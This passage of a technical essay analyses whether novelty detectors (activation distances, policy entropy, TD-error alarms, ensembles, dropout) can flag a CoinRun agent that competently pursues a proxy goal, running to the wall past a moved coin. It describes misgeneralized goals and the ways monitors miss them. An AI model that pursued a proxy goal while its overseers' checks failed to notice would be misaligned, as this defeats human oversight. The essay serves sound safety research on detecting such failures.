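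Two different screens will rarely produce exactly the same activations, so in practice what matters is how small the difference is. For the nearest-neighbour score, the triangle inequality gives

$$|S_k(s) - S_k(s')| \le \lVert f(s) - f(s') \rVert.$$

A coin that barely changes the activations also barely changes this score. The Mahalanobis score can be much more sensitive, because its square root can change by up to $\lVert f(s) - f(s') \rVert / \sqrt{\lambda_{min}}$, where $\lambda_{min}$ is the smallest variance of the training activations in any direction. If the activations hardly varied in some direction during training, $\lambda_{min}$ is close to zero, and even a tiny change in that direction can trigger an alarm.

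The claim about training is harder to establish. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) supports it with a simple example, in which an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The paper defines an optimal representation as the most compressed one that allows the best possible performance. For the actor, this representation needs only two states, one for situations where it should accept the part and one for situations where it should reject it, and can discard everything else about the scene.

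A CoinRun actor compressed to the same degree would have one state for each best action. Two screens where the learned policy runs right would produce the same activations, whether or not there was a coin on the ledge. But PPO does not directly reward compression, so the example shows only what an actor could discard without losing reward.

Garcin and colleagues also measured what information trained agents retain in their activations, using the 16 Procgen games. They gave the actor and critic separate networks and compared each with the network the two normally share. They used mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The separate actor's activations contained 20% less information than the shared network's about which training level the agent was in. They contained 96% less about whether two moments were consecutive, but 23% more about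 which action had led from one to the next.

However, the actor kept some information it could have discarded. Its activations contained 37% more information about future reward, although nobody had trained it to predict reward. The researchers attribute this to the critic, which led the agent to visit situations that themselves contained more information about reward.

The original CoinRun agents used a shared network for the actor and the critic, so their activations also had to support the critic's estimate of how far away the reward was. Because the coin was always beside the wall, the distance to the wall gave the same estimate as the distance to the coin. Neither the actor nor the critic therefore needed to represent the coin as a separate feature.

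### Features can survive without being used

An agent can also ignore a feature that is still present in its activations. Suppose the last layer has 256 activations, which feed into scores for 15 actions and one value estimate. Only the 14 independent differences between action scores affect the action probabilities, so the probabilities and the value together depend on at most 15 directions in the activations. The activations can vary along the other 241 or more directions without affecting behaviour. A coin could change the activations along one of these directions while the agent ran past it as before.

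Networks often retain such unused features. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers to label coloured, textured shapes by colour, texture or shape, then trained linear decoders to read all three features from the activations. The classifiers had partly suppressed the other two features, but the decoders still recovered them more often than chance, usually more easily from earlier layers than from later ones. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) reports a similar pattern for networks with memory, which represented irrelevant features well, though less robustly than relevant ones.

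In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen made two features each predict the label perfectly, much as the coin and the wall both predict reward in CoinRun. The trained classifiers always represented one feature much more clearly than the other. The less clearly represented feature was sometimes harder to decode from the trained classifier than from an untrained network. Colour was represented more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture, matching how easily each could be decoded from untrained networks. If CoinRun agents behave similarly and the wall is the easier feature to extract, training could weaken the coin's representation without erasing it.

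Mahalanobis distance may be able to detect novelty from only a weak trace in the activations. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) studied a classifier of small photographs with 512 activations in its last layer. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to rank directions by how much the training activations varied along them. Classification using the top nine components was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. Accuracy fell to 20.5% with only the remaining 503, compared with about 10% for guessing.

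Those remaining components were nevertheless better for detecting novelty. When the researchers showed the network photographs of house numbers, a Mahalanobis detector restricted to them had an AUROC of 0.941. One restricted to the top nine had 0.881. The score can be rewritten to show why:

$$\sum_{i} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the deviation from the mean along component $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training data along it. Dividing by $\lambda_i$ gives a large weight to deviations in directions that normally stay almost constant.

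This is encouraging for detecting the moved coin. If some direction in the activations encoded whether the coin was beside the wall, the activations would have varied very little along it in training, because the coin was always beside the wall. The detector would then give this direction a large weight. However, the moved coin may be harder to detect than house numbers, which differ from the training photographs in many ways at once, because moving a coin changes only a few pixels on an otherwise familiar screen.

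### Label blindness

Two theorems give conditions under which a feature should disappear completely. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, consider networks that learn without category labels, by solving some other task such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Suppose an input consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the task depends only on $x_1$. Let $z$ be the representation that the network learns, and suppose that it keeps everything the task needs and nothing more. Then

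$$I(x_2; z) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. A detector built on $z$ cannot recognise new categories that depend only on $x_2$. The researchers call this *label blindness*. For instance, a network that learns to tell faces apart might never learn to represent their expressions, so it could not notice an expression missing from its training data.

The theorem assumes that the parts are independent and that the network compresses as far as possible. When some information survives compression, the researchers use Fano's inequality to calculate a minimum error rate. For example, suppose a detector is used to detect whether a coin has moved, both answers are equally likely, and the activations contain 0.1 bits of information about the answer. The detector will be wrong at least 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

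Yang, Yu and Desell introduced an "adjacent OOD" benchmark to test for label blindness. They hold out a random 25% of the categories in a dataset, such as facial expressions, car models or types of food, train on the rest, and test whether a detector recognises images from the missing categories as novel. The familiar and novel images come from the same source and share most of their features.

One of their networks learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture. Mahalanobis detection on this network had an AUROC of 0.550 for faces, 0.527 for cars and 0.644 for food. The top-answer confidence of a classifier trained with labels did better, at 0.708, 0.692 and 0.788. The same kind of label-free network performs well when the novel images come from a very different dataset, so the usual benchmarks don't reveal this weakness. It also did reasonably well on adjacent categories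 of small photographs whose classes look less alike.

The theorem does not transfer directly to CoinRun, where the closest equivalent of the learning task is earning reward. If $x_2$ is the coin's position, it is not independent of the rest of the scene in training, because the coin is always at the wall. If $x_2$ is instead whether the coin is beside the wall, it never varies in training, so it is independent of everything there and its mutual information with any representation is zero on the training levels. This zero value does not determine how the network would respond if the coin moved.

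A related theorem by Yang, Kar and colleagues concerns classifiers trained with labels on a single kind of image, such as microscope slides. Features that identify the kind of image do not help to tell the labeled categories apart, so a fully compressed representation would lose these features. But here too, the training loss depends only on the training images. A network could discard these features on every slide and still react to a photograph of a street, without increasing its loss.

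Experiments suggest that the loss of information is only partial. Researchers fine-tuned an image network on each of several specialised datasets and tested it on unrelated images. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured how many unrelated images it accepted. On average, a detector that used the classifier's confidence accepted 38.9% of the unrelated images. Of the detectors that used activations, a nearest-neighbour detector accepted 25.8% and a Mahalanobis detector 16.2%, so the activations contained evidence of novelty that was missing from the confidence scores.

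A general-purpose vision network without fine-tuning did far better, accepting only 0.9% of unrelated images. But when the researchers held out categories from the specialised dataset itself, this network accepted 79.7% of the novel images, compared with 59.9% for the Mahalanobis detector on the fine-tuned network. A moved coin is closer to this second test because the scene still comes from the same game, so using a general vision network's activations instead of the agent's might not reveal the change.

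### A trace too weak to notice

Even if a feature survives, variation in the other activations can hide it. Suppose a layer has 256 activations that are independent and follow a standard normal distribution on familiar screens. The squared distance from the mean then has an average of 256 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 256} \approx 22.6$. If a misplaced coin shifts one activation by 3, a large change for that activation alone, the average squared distance rises by $3^2 = 9$, which is less than half a standard deviation.

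This rise is less than half a standard deviation. The squared distance also varies slightly more on the new screens, with a variance of 548 instead of 512, so the AUROC is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{9}{\sqrt{512 + 548}}\right) \approx 0.61,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar screens would flag only about 11% of those with a misplaced coin. A detector that looked at the right activation alone, scoring it by its squared value, would have an AUROC of about 0.97. To reach 0.95 with all 256, the shift would have to be about 7.6 standard deviations.

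Mahalanobis distance can avoid this problem if the activations hardly varied along the relevant direction in training. Suppose the activation along that direction normally has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the coin shifts it by 1. That shift of 10 standard deviations adds 100 to the squared distance and raises the AUROC above 0.99. The nearest-neighbour score does not rescale the activations, so the same shift would be almost undetectable among 255 other activations with a standard deviation of 1.

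Li and colleagues measured how much these two problems affect image detectors. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the activations of both familiar and novel images. An ordinary detector is trained without the novel images, so the oracle's performance serves as an upper limit on the detector's. They attribute the oracle's remaining errors to novel images whose activations are indistinguishable from those of familiar images. The true limit might be somewhat higher, because a nonlinear classifier could find differences that a linear one misses.

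The dogs that the small classifier could not separate from cats are an extreme case. Larger networks separate familiar and novel images better, but even for the largest model tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC in separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95.

The researchers then used both familiar and novel images to choose the most informative components for a Mahalanobis detector. Dropping the others raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, this removed nearly all of the gap between the detector and the oracle, so irrelevant features had caused most of that gap.

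However, a designer who does not know what will change cannot make this selection. The components that best revealed ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognising textures and pictures of plants and animals. Giving extra weight to low-variance directions does not always help either. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance of the activations with one that weighted all directions equally, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. For house numbers, by contrast, Kamoi and Kobayashi found that Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance by 0.939 to 0.893.

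*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives the best way to adjust activations before scoring them, given an assumption about what novel inputs look like. Assuming that novel inputs are noisier favours cutting off very large activations, for example, while assuming that they have more extreme values favours setting small activations to zero. The paper's own method was among the top three of 21 on every dataset tested, so some choices work across many kinds of image. But the method still depends on an assumption about novel inputs, and a familiar object in a new position may not fit that assumption.

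### From image classifiers to agents

In agents, as in other networks, a novelty detector that reads activations cannot distinguish two inputs that produce identical activations, and it can miss a weak signal among many dimensions. It is less clear how often either problem occurs, because existing experiments used different agents and different changes from those in CoinRun.

In the Atari study, Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested their detectors on six games. They created novel observations by adding random noise to the screen, making small adversarial changes designed to mislead the agent, or inserting frames from a different game. Half of the test observations were novel, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For frames from a different game, the basic Mahalanobis detector was right between 49% and 52% of the time in eight of the 12 pairs of games.

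A robust version estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered part of the training data. It scored above 80% in 10 of the 12 pairs, but only 46.4% when an agent trained on Asterix received frames from Space Invaders. The activations may still have differed between games in the failed pairs, because the study measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, and a badly placed threshold can give 50% even if the novel frames have higher scores. The researchers had also used PCA to reduce the 512 activations to 50 dimensions, which discards many of the low-variance directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found useful.

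None of these changes separates a proxy goal from an intended one. A frame from another game gives the agent no coherent task, and noise leaves the right action the same. High accuracy on such tests would therefore be weak evidence that a detector would react to a misplaced coin. Controllers may still come to rely on these scores. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses the distance to decide when to switch from a reinforcement learning controller to an alternative. It measures that distance in a separate representation of the sensor readings instead of the policy's own activations. The score therefore doesn't depend on what information the policy has discarded, but the separate representation may discard other information.

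To find out which failure occurs in CoinRun, an experimenter could take screens from familiar levels and edit each one so that the coin lies on a ledge. They could then train an oracle to separate the activations of the original screens from those of the edited ones, and test it on levels it has not seen. If the oracle does no better than guessing, the layer has probably lost the coin's position, at least in any form that a linear classifier can read. If the oracle succeeds while the ordinary detector fails, the information is present, but larger variation in the activations hides it from the detector.

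If both succeed, the experimenter should repeat the test with a harmless edit of similar size, such as moving a crate that is not in the agent's way. If the detector gives both edits the same score, it is responding to the unusual layout, and the score can't show which edit makes the goals diverge.

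## Reading uncertainty from the agent's actions and value estimates

A detector that reads latent activations has to distinguish the misplaced coin from everything else they encode. The agent's outputs are far smaller, consisting in CoinRun of 15 action probabilities and one value estimate. Researchers have used both to detect unfamiliar situations, hoping that the agent will spread probability across more actions or that its reward predictions will become less accurate. But both outputs depend on the goal the agent has learned, and an agent that has learned the wrong goal may still assign high probability to a single action.

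### Five scores for an action distribution

The actor's last layer gives each action $a$ a raw number $z_a$, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compare five ways of reducing these numbers to one score.

| Score | Formula | Sign of uncertainty |
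|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | $\max_a \pi_a$ | Low |
| Maximum logit | $\max_a z_a$ | Low |
| Margin | Highest probability minus second highest | Low |
| Entropy | $-\sum_a \pi_a \log \pi_a$ | High |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_a e^{z_a}$ | High |

Suppose an agent has only four actions: run right, jump right, stand still and run left. A confident agent might give them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which have a maximum of 0.97 and an entropy of 0.17, using natural logarithms. An agent undecided between running right and jumping right might give them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, which have a maximum of 0.49 and an entropy of 0.79. The highest possible entropy with four actions is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

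Maximum logit and energy depend on the overall level of the logits, which does not affect the other three scores. Adding 5 to every logit raises the maximum logit by 5 and lowers the energy by 5, but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that this overall level helps to reveal novel inputs. In one of their examples, a classifier gave its top label a probability of 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

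They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images. On average over six sets of novel images, the energy detector wrongly accepted 33% and the maximum-probability detector 51%. But the energy detector's average AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.919 compared with 0.909, and it was lower on two of the six sets. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) had reported a similar advantage for the maximum logit on larger image datasets.

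It is unclear whether this advantage applies to agents. PPO's policy loss depends only on the action probabilities, so training does not directly constrain the offset. The offset might still change when the screen looks strange, but it has no particular connection to the agent's goal.

### Which action is best, and is this situation new?

Action probabilities show which actions the learned policy prefers. If an agent has fully learned the proxy goal and chooses evenly among the $m$ best actions for it, $A_P(s)$, the entropy of its action distribution is $\log m$. This value does not depend on $A_I(s)$, the set of best actions for the intended goal.

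When a coin lies on a ledge overhead and the quickest way to the wall is to keep running, $m = 1$ and the entropy is zero. At a familiar fork where a high route and a low route are equally quick, $m = 2$ and the entropy is about 0.69. An entropy detector would therefore rank the harmless fork as more anomalous than the ledge, where the goals diverge. Maximum probability and margin would produce the same wrong ranking.

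Entropy could rise at the coin if the agent had learned something of both goals. An agent that saw a few randomly placed coins in training might tend both to jump for the coin and to keep running, which would divide its action probability between the two. This would be a useful warning, but it requires training levels in which the goals already diverged. An unfamiliar layout might also change the logits for reasons unrelated to either goal.

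PPO adds another source of spread. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Adaptive Exploration* (2024) writes the quantity that PPO maximises as

$$L^{CLIP} - c_1 L^{VF} + c_2 H(\pi),$$

where $L^{CLIP}$ favours actions that did better than the critic predicted, $L^{VF}$ is the critic's error and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. The last term is the small bonus for randomness. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) describes its effect as encouraging a policy that succeeds while acting as randomly as possible.

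A one-step decision shows how much randomness this allows. If each action has a fixed advantage $A_a$ over the critic's prediction, the policy that maximises the average advantage plus $c_2 H(\pi)$ has

$$\pi_a \propto e^{A_a / c_2}.$$

In CoinRun, an agent 100 steps from the coin loses only about 0.009 in value by wasting one step. With $c_2 = 0.01$, the best action would be about 2.5 times as probable as the wasteful one. A move into lava loses the state's entire value of about 9.05, so its probability would be practically zero. Real implementations usually rescale rewards and advantages, which changes these figures, but entropy should still be high on safe, familiar ground, where the choice of action hardly matters, and low beside a hazard.

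Removing the entropy bonus would not make confidence a better guide to novelty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) studies language models rewarded only for correct answers. Without an entropy term, nothing penalises extreme confidence in one correct answer. The paper argues that the optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct answer, but a policy that mixed several correct answers would earn just as much. The paper also argues that because logits change continuously with the input, a large gap between them at a training input persists for nearby inputs, even where the correct answer has changed. This matters more for CoinRun, where a screen with a moved coin differs from a training screen by only a few pixels.

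### The same confusion in classifiers

Li and colleagues distinguish *label uncertainty*, doubt about which known label is correct, from *OOD uncertainty*, doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. Logits measure label uncertainty, but detectors use them as a substitute for a measure of OOD uncertainty.

A familiar image can have more than one right label, just as the fork has two good routes. Many photographs in ImageNet contain objects from several categories. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs and found that classifiers were considerably less certain about them than about other familiar images. Detectors separated them from the new categories in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

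Novel images can also produce confident answers. Detectors did no better than chance at recognising pictures of striped textures as novel. In a further test of 14 models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, maximum probability, maximum logit, entropy and energy let through over 60% of novel images on average. In a language task, a model classified the relation between two sentences with 96.3% accuracy, but the same kinds of score let through more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

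Li and colleagues combined logits with latent activations by adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to maximum probability. This helped some models recognise textures but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD. The logits are computed from the same activations, so familiar and novel inputs that overlap in the activations also overlap in the logits.

Another remedy is *outlier exposure*, which trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all labels on a separate set of novel images. This improved detection on most benchmarks for new categories but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories with a changed appearance. An agent trained this way might hesitate at every new background, and it would learn to hesitate at misplaced coins only if the designers included similar examples in the novel set.

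### Policy entropy in agents

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested entropy on CoinRun. They hypothesized that training makes an agent decisive in the situations it encounters, so its entropy should be higher elsewhere. In each of 40 runs, they trained a PPO agent on four levels for 2.5 million timesteps. They kept the eight agents that reached the maximum reward in training, then compared screens from each agent's four levels with screens from newly generated levels.

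The trained agents' entropy had a median AUROC of 0.63 and ranged from 0.52 to 0.76. Three detectors fitted to the screens had medians of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.69. The best detector was the entropy of the same agents after their first training update, with a median of 0.74. At that stage an agent has hardly learned to play, so this result is unlikely to come from agents acting more decisively in familiar situations. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network begins with general visual features that happen to separate old levels from new ones, then concentrates on features that matter for reward.

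The experiment tested only for unfamiliar layouts. The coin was at the far right in both sets of levels, so the goals never diverged. The agents had also trained on only four levels, whereas those in the original goal misgeneralization experiments trained on 100,000 and handled new layouts well. Sedlmeier and colleagues leave open how entropy behaves when a policy generalises successfully. A CoinRun agent that competently runs past the coin is such a case, and the figure of 0.63 is probably too optimistic for it.

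None of the eight default detectors in Mittag and colleagues' later benchmark, *OOD-RL-Bench*, uses action probabilities or value estimates. Danesh and colleagues tested scores based on these in 19 environments where an agent could hand control to an expert. Scores based on logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of these environments, but handing over control at random was also among the strongest methods. Many of the new conditions made the task harder, as in a more difficult version of CoinRun, so the scores could succeed by detecting the agent's lack of skill.

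Entropy alone can cause false alarms when used to predict a robot's failures. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) studied robots that learned from human demonstrations. At each decision, they sampled a batch of planned movements and measured their entropy, or how widely they were scattered. A few tight clusters counted as low entropy, because a robot may have several good ways to grasp an object. Entropy still rose temporarily in some successful runs, so they raised an alarm only when entropy was high and the policy's latent activations were also unusual.

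This combination detected failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods in five environments. It would have a drawback for goal misgeneralization, because the confident action distribution would suppress the alarm even if the activations revealed the misplaced coin.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested the same entropy score on robots that follow written instructions. The rank correlation between a policy's average uncertainty on a task and its tendency to fail was 0.43. The best score based on disagreement between two policies reached 0.75, and a different score from a single policy reached 0.77. The entropy of the language model inside the robot's policy had a correlation of about −0.09. These figures measure how well each score predicts which tasks a robot fails, not whether the score rises just before a robot competently does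 the wrong thing.

### When the expected reward does not arrive

The critic offers a different kind of signal, because later events can contradict its predictions. After the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

The temporal-difference error compares the critic's old value estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted new estimate. If the critic is accurate, these errors average zero, so an average that stays away from zero after deployment suggests that something has changed.

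Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues (2023), in *DeepADMR*, built an alarm on this principle for PPO agents that route messages through a network of moving radios. They trained the agents on networks of 12 radios, then tested them with 50 radios or with a jammer that blocked acknowledgements of delivered messages. Single TD errors are noisy, so the alarm accumulates evidence. It calculates the probability $p_t$ of seeing an error at least as unusual in normal operation, and updates a running total:

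$$g_t = \max\!\left(0,\; g_{t-1} + \log\frac{\alpha}{p_t}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, an error with $p_t = 0.005$ adds about 2.3 to the total, and an ordinary error with $p_t = 0.5$ subtracts the same amount. The alarm sounds when the total, $g_t$, reaches a threshold. Both the jammer and the larger network produced persistent deviations.

A jammed acknowledgement resembles a missing coin because an expected reward fails to arrive in both cases. Suppose the critic in CoinRun has learned the proxy goal perfectly. It estimates a value of 10 just before the agent reaches the wall, and 9.32 when the agent is 70 steps further back. The value after an episode ends is zero.

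| Event | $r$ | $V(s)$ | $V(s')$ | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs past a coin 70 steps before the wall | 0 | 9.32 | 9.33 | 0 |
| Agent touches that coin by accident | 10 | 9.32 | 0 | +0.68 |
| Agent touches a coin at the wall, as in training | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent reaches a bare wall and the estimate falls to 6 | 0 | 10 | 6 | −4.01 |
| Agent reaches a bare wall and the estimate stays at 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −0.01 |

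When the agent runs past the coin, there is no prediction error, because the critic predicted no reward there and the agent is getting closer to the wall as predicted. The error is larger when the agent gets the coin by accident.

The error at the wall depends on whether the critic's estimate falls when the coin is missing. If it falls, the error is large and negative. If it stays high, the critic in effect keeps predicting that the reward will come on the next step, and the error at each step has a magnitude of only $(1-\gamma) \times 10 = 0.01$. The small error is more likely, since Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates.

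Yahja and colleagues' alarm would probably not register an error of 0.01 as unusual, so its running total would stay near zero. Adding up the signed errors would work better. Each intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once, so random fluctuations mostly cancel while the steady loss remains. The sum would reach −3 after about 300 steps at the wall, well within a 1,000-step episode but long after the agent missed the coin. Action scores have a similar timing problem. Trinh and colleagues found that they rarely triggered a request for help at the coin itself.

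The calculation also requires the true reward $r$ after deployment. CoinRun supplies it automatically, but many real tasks do not. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) studies agents whose rewards are only sometimes observable. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves, so the agent no longer observes its reward even though the task has not changed. Treating the missing reward as zero would cause false alarms, because touching a coin at the wall would then give an error of $0 + 0 - 10 = -10$.

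Yahja and colleagues originally trained their agents by rewarding every radio along a successful route. They had to restrict the reward to radios that received an acknowledgement themselves, so that each could calculate its own TD error in operation.

If designers can observe whether the agent gets the coin, it is simpler to count missed coins, as Farid and colleagues' cost-based detector would. Otherwise, they might train a separate model to predict the reward from the screen. But if that model learns only from levels with the coin at the far right, it could also predict a reward when the agent reaches the wall without the coin.

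## Why ensembles and dropout can agree on the wrong goal

A single agent's action probabilities and value estimates reflect the one goal it learned. Agents trained separately might learn different goals, and comparing them could then reveal the conflict directly. If one agent heads for the coin and another for the wall, their actions differ once the two routes separate, even on a screen where neither agent is uncertain. But this works only if the agents learn different goals, and separately trained networks often make the same mistakes.

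### Entropy and disagreement

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) explain that the resulting networks differ because many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and different starting points lead to different settings.

*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one trained network. The experimenter switches off a random selection of its units, records the output, and repeats this with other random selections. Like ensembles, the method is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about which model is right.

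Let $\pi_m$ be the action distribution of member $m$ in an ensemble of $M$ agents, all looking at the same screen, and let $\bar\pi$ be the average of these distributions. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, set out the usual way to split the entropy of the average:

$$H(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(\pi_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} D_{KL}(\pi_m \,\|\, \bar\pi).$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy, which is high when each member is undecided. The second is the *mutual information* between the action and the choice of member, or *disagreement* for short. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

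Suppose the coin is to the agent's left, the wall is to its right, and only two actions matter. The table gives the entropies in bits.

| Five members | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give "right" 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| All give "right" 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Four give "right" 0.95, one gives "left" 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Three give "right" 0.95, two give "left" 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

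The ensemble's total uncertainty can be the same when all five members are uncertain as when three confidently favor one action and two confidently favor another. Only the disagreement term distinguishes these cases, and a single agent's entropy has no such term.

Agents can also disagree where the goals agree. At a familiar fork with two equally quick routes, three agents might give the high route a probability of 0.95 while the other two give the low route 0.95. Their disagreement would be 0.69 bits, the same as in a conflict over the coin. An alarm based on disagreement therefore needs a threshold set on ordinary levels of disagreement, and many such forks would raise that threshold.

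### Why every member may run past the coin

The members of an ensemble usually train on the same levels. If the coin is beside the wall in every level, no member can learn which of the two earns the reward, even with different starting weights and different random moves during training. The bias of the network design and learning algorithm, which all members share, then determines which one they pursue. If that bias favours a simple rule about position over a small visual feature, every run may end with an agent that ignores the coin.

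Ensemble members can agree even if they learn different proxies, since "move right" and "reach the wall" require the same actions on an ordinary level where the coin has been moved. They disagree only if at least one member has learned a goal that requires a different action at the point where the proxy and the intended goal first diverge.

Suppose each run independently learns some rightward proxy with probability $p$, and otherwise learns to seek the coin. All five members of an ensemble then run past the coin with probability $p^5$, which is 0.95 when $p = 0.99$ and 0.17 when $p = 0.7$. Modest variation between runs would therefore make an ensemble far more useful.

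Adding members helps much less when $p$ is high. A 95% chance of including at least one coin-seeker requires nine members at $p = 0.7$ and 299 at $p = 0.99$. Even then, if each of the 299 members gives its preferred action a probability of 0.95, a lone coin-seeker would raise the disagreement to only about 0.013 bits. The experimenter could instead look for the most unusual member, but among 299 members, one will often do something odd for unrelated reasons.

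Published experiments give only a rough idea of $p$. At least four groups have trained agents with the coin always at the far right: Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues, and Trinh and colleagues. All four reported agents that headed for the end of the level instead of the coin. If every value of $p$ seemed equally likely beforehand, four such results out of four would make the chance that five more agents all learn the proxy

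$$\int_0^1 p^5 \cdot 5p^4 \, dp = \frac{1}{2}.$$

This calculation treats the four results as a fair sample. Researchers who failed to reproduce the effect may have been less likely to publish, which would make the true $p$ lower than the results suggest.

The value of $p$ also depends on the training levels. When Shah and colleagues placed coins at random in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, their agent later collected coins anywhere in the level. At some amount of variation between that and a fixed coin, some runs may learn one goal and some the other. An ensemble would be most informative there, but designers who vary the coin's position have already anticipated that the agent could learn the wrong goal.

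### Why dropout may vary less

Dropout starts from one trained agent, so its samples are variations on a single solution. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers of small photographs from different starting points and compared their predictions with those of networks sampled around one solution by dropout and three other methods. The sampled networks made predictions close to the original's, even when their weights had moved some distance from it. Independently trained networks differed more from one another at the same accuracy, and the gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

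They also showed the classifiers photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from training. A measure of divergence closely related to the disagreement term was 0.384 for independent runs and between 0.034 and 0.155 for networks taken from a single training run or sampled around its solution. They gave no figure for dropout in this test, so the evidence about dropout on novel inputs is indirect.

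A simple calculation shows why dropout might not change an agent's mind. Suppose an agent prefers right to left by 3 in its logits, which gives "right" a probability of about 0.95. Suppose also that 100 units in the last layer contribute 0.03 each to that gap. If the experimenter switches off each unit with probability 0.1 and rescales the others to keep the average unchanged, the gap has a standard deviation of

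$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.03^2 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9}} = 0.1.$$

Nearly every sample then has a gap between 2.7 and 3.3, so the probability of "right" stays between about 0.94 and 0.96. The samples would vary more if a few units carried the whole preference, or if the experimenter also applied dropout to earlier layers. Even then, the result mainly measures how much the agent's choice depends on particular units, and gives little evidence about whether another goal would have fitted the training data equally well.

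### Equally good models can still differ

The argument that ensemble members will agree on the wrong goal assumes that shared biases nearly always lead them to the same solution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to doubt this. The paper calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data resembling the training data. These models can behave very differently on other kinds of data, and the random seed alone can determine which one training produces.

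One of the paper's examples is an epidemic model whose unknowns are the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of infection $D$. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the early data determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.3 a day is consistent with both $\beta = 0.5$, $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.4$, $D = 10$. In the paper's simulation, pairs that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

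The same simulation shows how an ensemble could fail. The fitted values depended on the starting guess for $D$, and the spread of forecasts depended on how the researchers drew those guesses. If all the members started from similar guesses, their forecasts would agree even though the data supported very different forecasts.

Deep networks with similar accuracy can still label many images differently. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and all were close to 75.9% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On average, a pair of them disagreed on 16% of those photographs. They disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same types of object.

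This favours ensembles as detectors of unfamiliar images. It is weaker evidence about a competent agent with the wrong goal, because the classifiers performed poorly, averaging only 25.9% accuracy on ObjectNet. They also shared many errors. Two classifiers agreed on 49.1% of the images but could both have been right on at most 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 23%.

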